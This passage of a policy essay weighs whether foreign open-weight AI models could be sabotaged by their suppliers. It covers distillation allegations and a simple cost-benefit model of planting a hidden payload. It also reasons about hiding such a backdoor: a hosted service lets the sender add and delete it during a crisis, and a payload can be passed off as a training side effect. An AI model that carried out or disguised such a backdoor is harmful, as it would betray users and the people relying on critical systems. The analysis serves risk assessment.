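Some of the accusers have commercial interests. Lawfare relays a claim that leading American AI companies or their allies have lobbied the Trump administration to ban open-weight models, which undercut their prices. A separate complaint is about copying. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of training their models on vast numbers of answers taken from American models. A Chinese trade researcher in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese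 AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) attributes such allegations to American anxiety. The allegations concern how the developers made the models, so even if true, they don't show that the models will harm their users.

An American company that noticed the copying could expose the Chinese developers to a Trojan horse by supplying corrupted answers. The three agencies report that the copiers already check for such countermeasures.

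Restricting the most sensitive uses makes more sense than a general ban, because it doesn't require proof of anyone's intentions. A hidden fault in a system that summarises complaints about holiday lets would do limited damage, while one in the controls of a power grid might cause a disaster the first time it took effect.

### When would sabotage pay?

A supplier that plants a payload risks losing its customers and provoking retaliation if somebody finds it. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *c* of a crisis in which the payload would be worth using, and a small chance *d* that somebody discovers it first. Let *G* be the sender's gain from using it and *L* the loss from being caught. The crisis comes before discovery with probability *c*/(*c* + *d*), so planting the payload is worthwhile on average only if

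*G*/*L* > *d*/*c*.

If the chance of discovery is 5% a year and the chance of a crisis is 1% a year, the gain from a single use has to be more than five times the loss from being caught.

China could lose a lot if a backdoor were proven, because even one could damage trust in every Chinese developer. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open-weight models partly offset American restrictions on advanced chips, attract help from developers around the world and make it easier for Chinese chipmakers to compete with Nvidia. Webster (2026) observes that the open releases have continued despite repeated predictions that Beijing would stop them, and quotes Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness". The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would be an overt use of power, and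 it wouldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded.

Open weights are also a risky place to hide a payload. Customers may replace a model after a year or two, and the sender then loses the chance to use the payload, but researchers can still examine old copies with better tools. A hosted service is much safer for the sender, who can add the payload when a crisis begins and delete it afterwards. Recipients who fear deliberate sabotage therefore have more reason to worry about hosted services, although the House committees' report of November 2026 focused on open weights.

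The threat of losing customers is a limited deterrent. A government might gain from an attack while a private company suffered most of the loss, and the company might be unable to refuse an order. The sender could also pass off a payload as a side effect of training, much as Crypto AG's owners wanted any fault in their cipher machines to look like a mistake. Spying can be useful for years without a crisis, and buyers often tolerate suspicion when a product is cheap, as the American carriers did with Huawei. A supplier that has already lost business in a country because of a ban has less to lose there by attacking its remaining customers.

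Even so, suppliers on Earth usually have something to lose. An alien civilisation that sent a hostile library would have no sales to protect and little reason to fear retaliation. *L* would therefore be close to zero, and even a small chance of success might make the attempt worthwhile.
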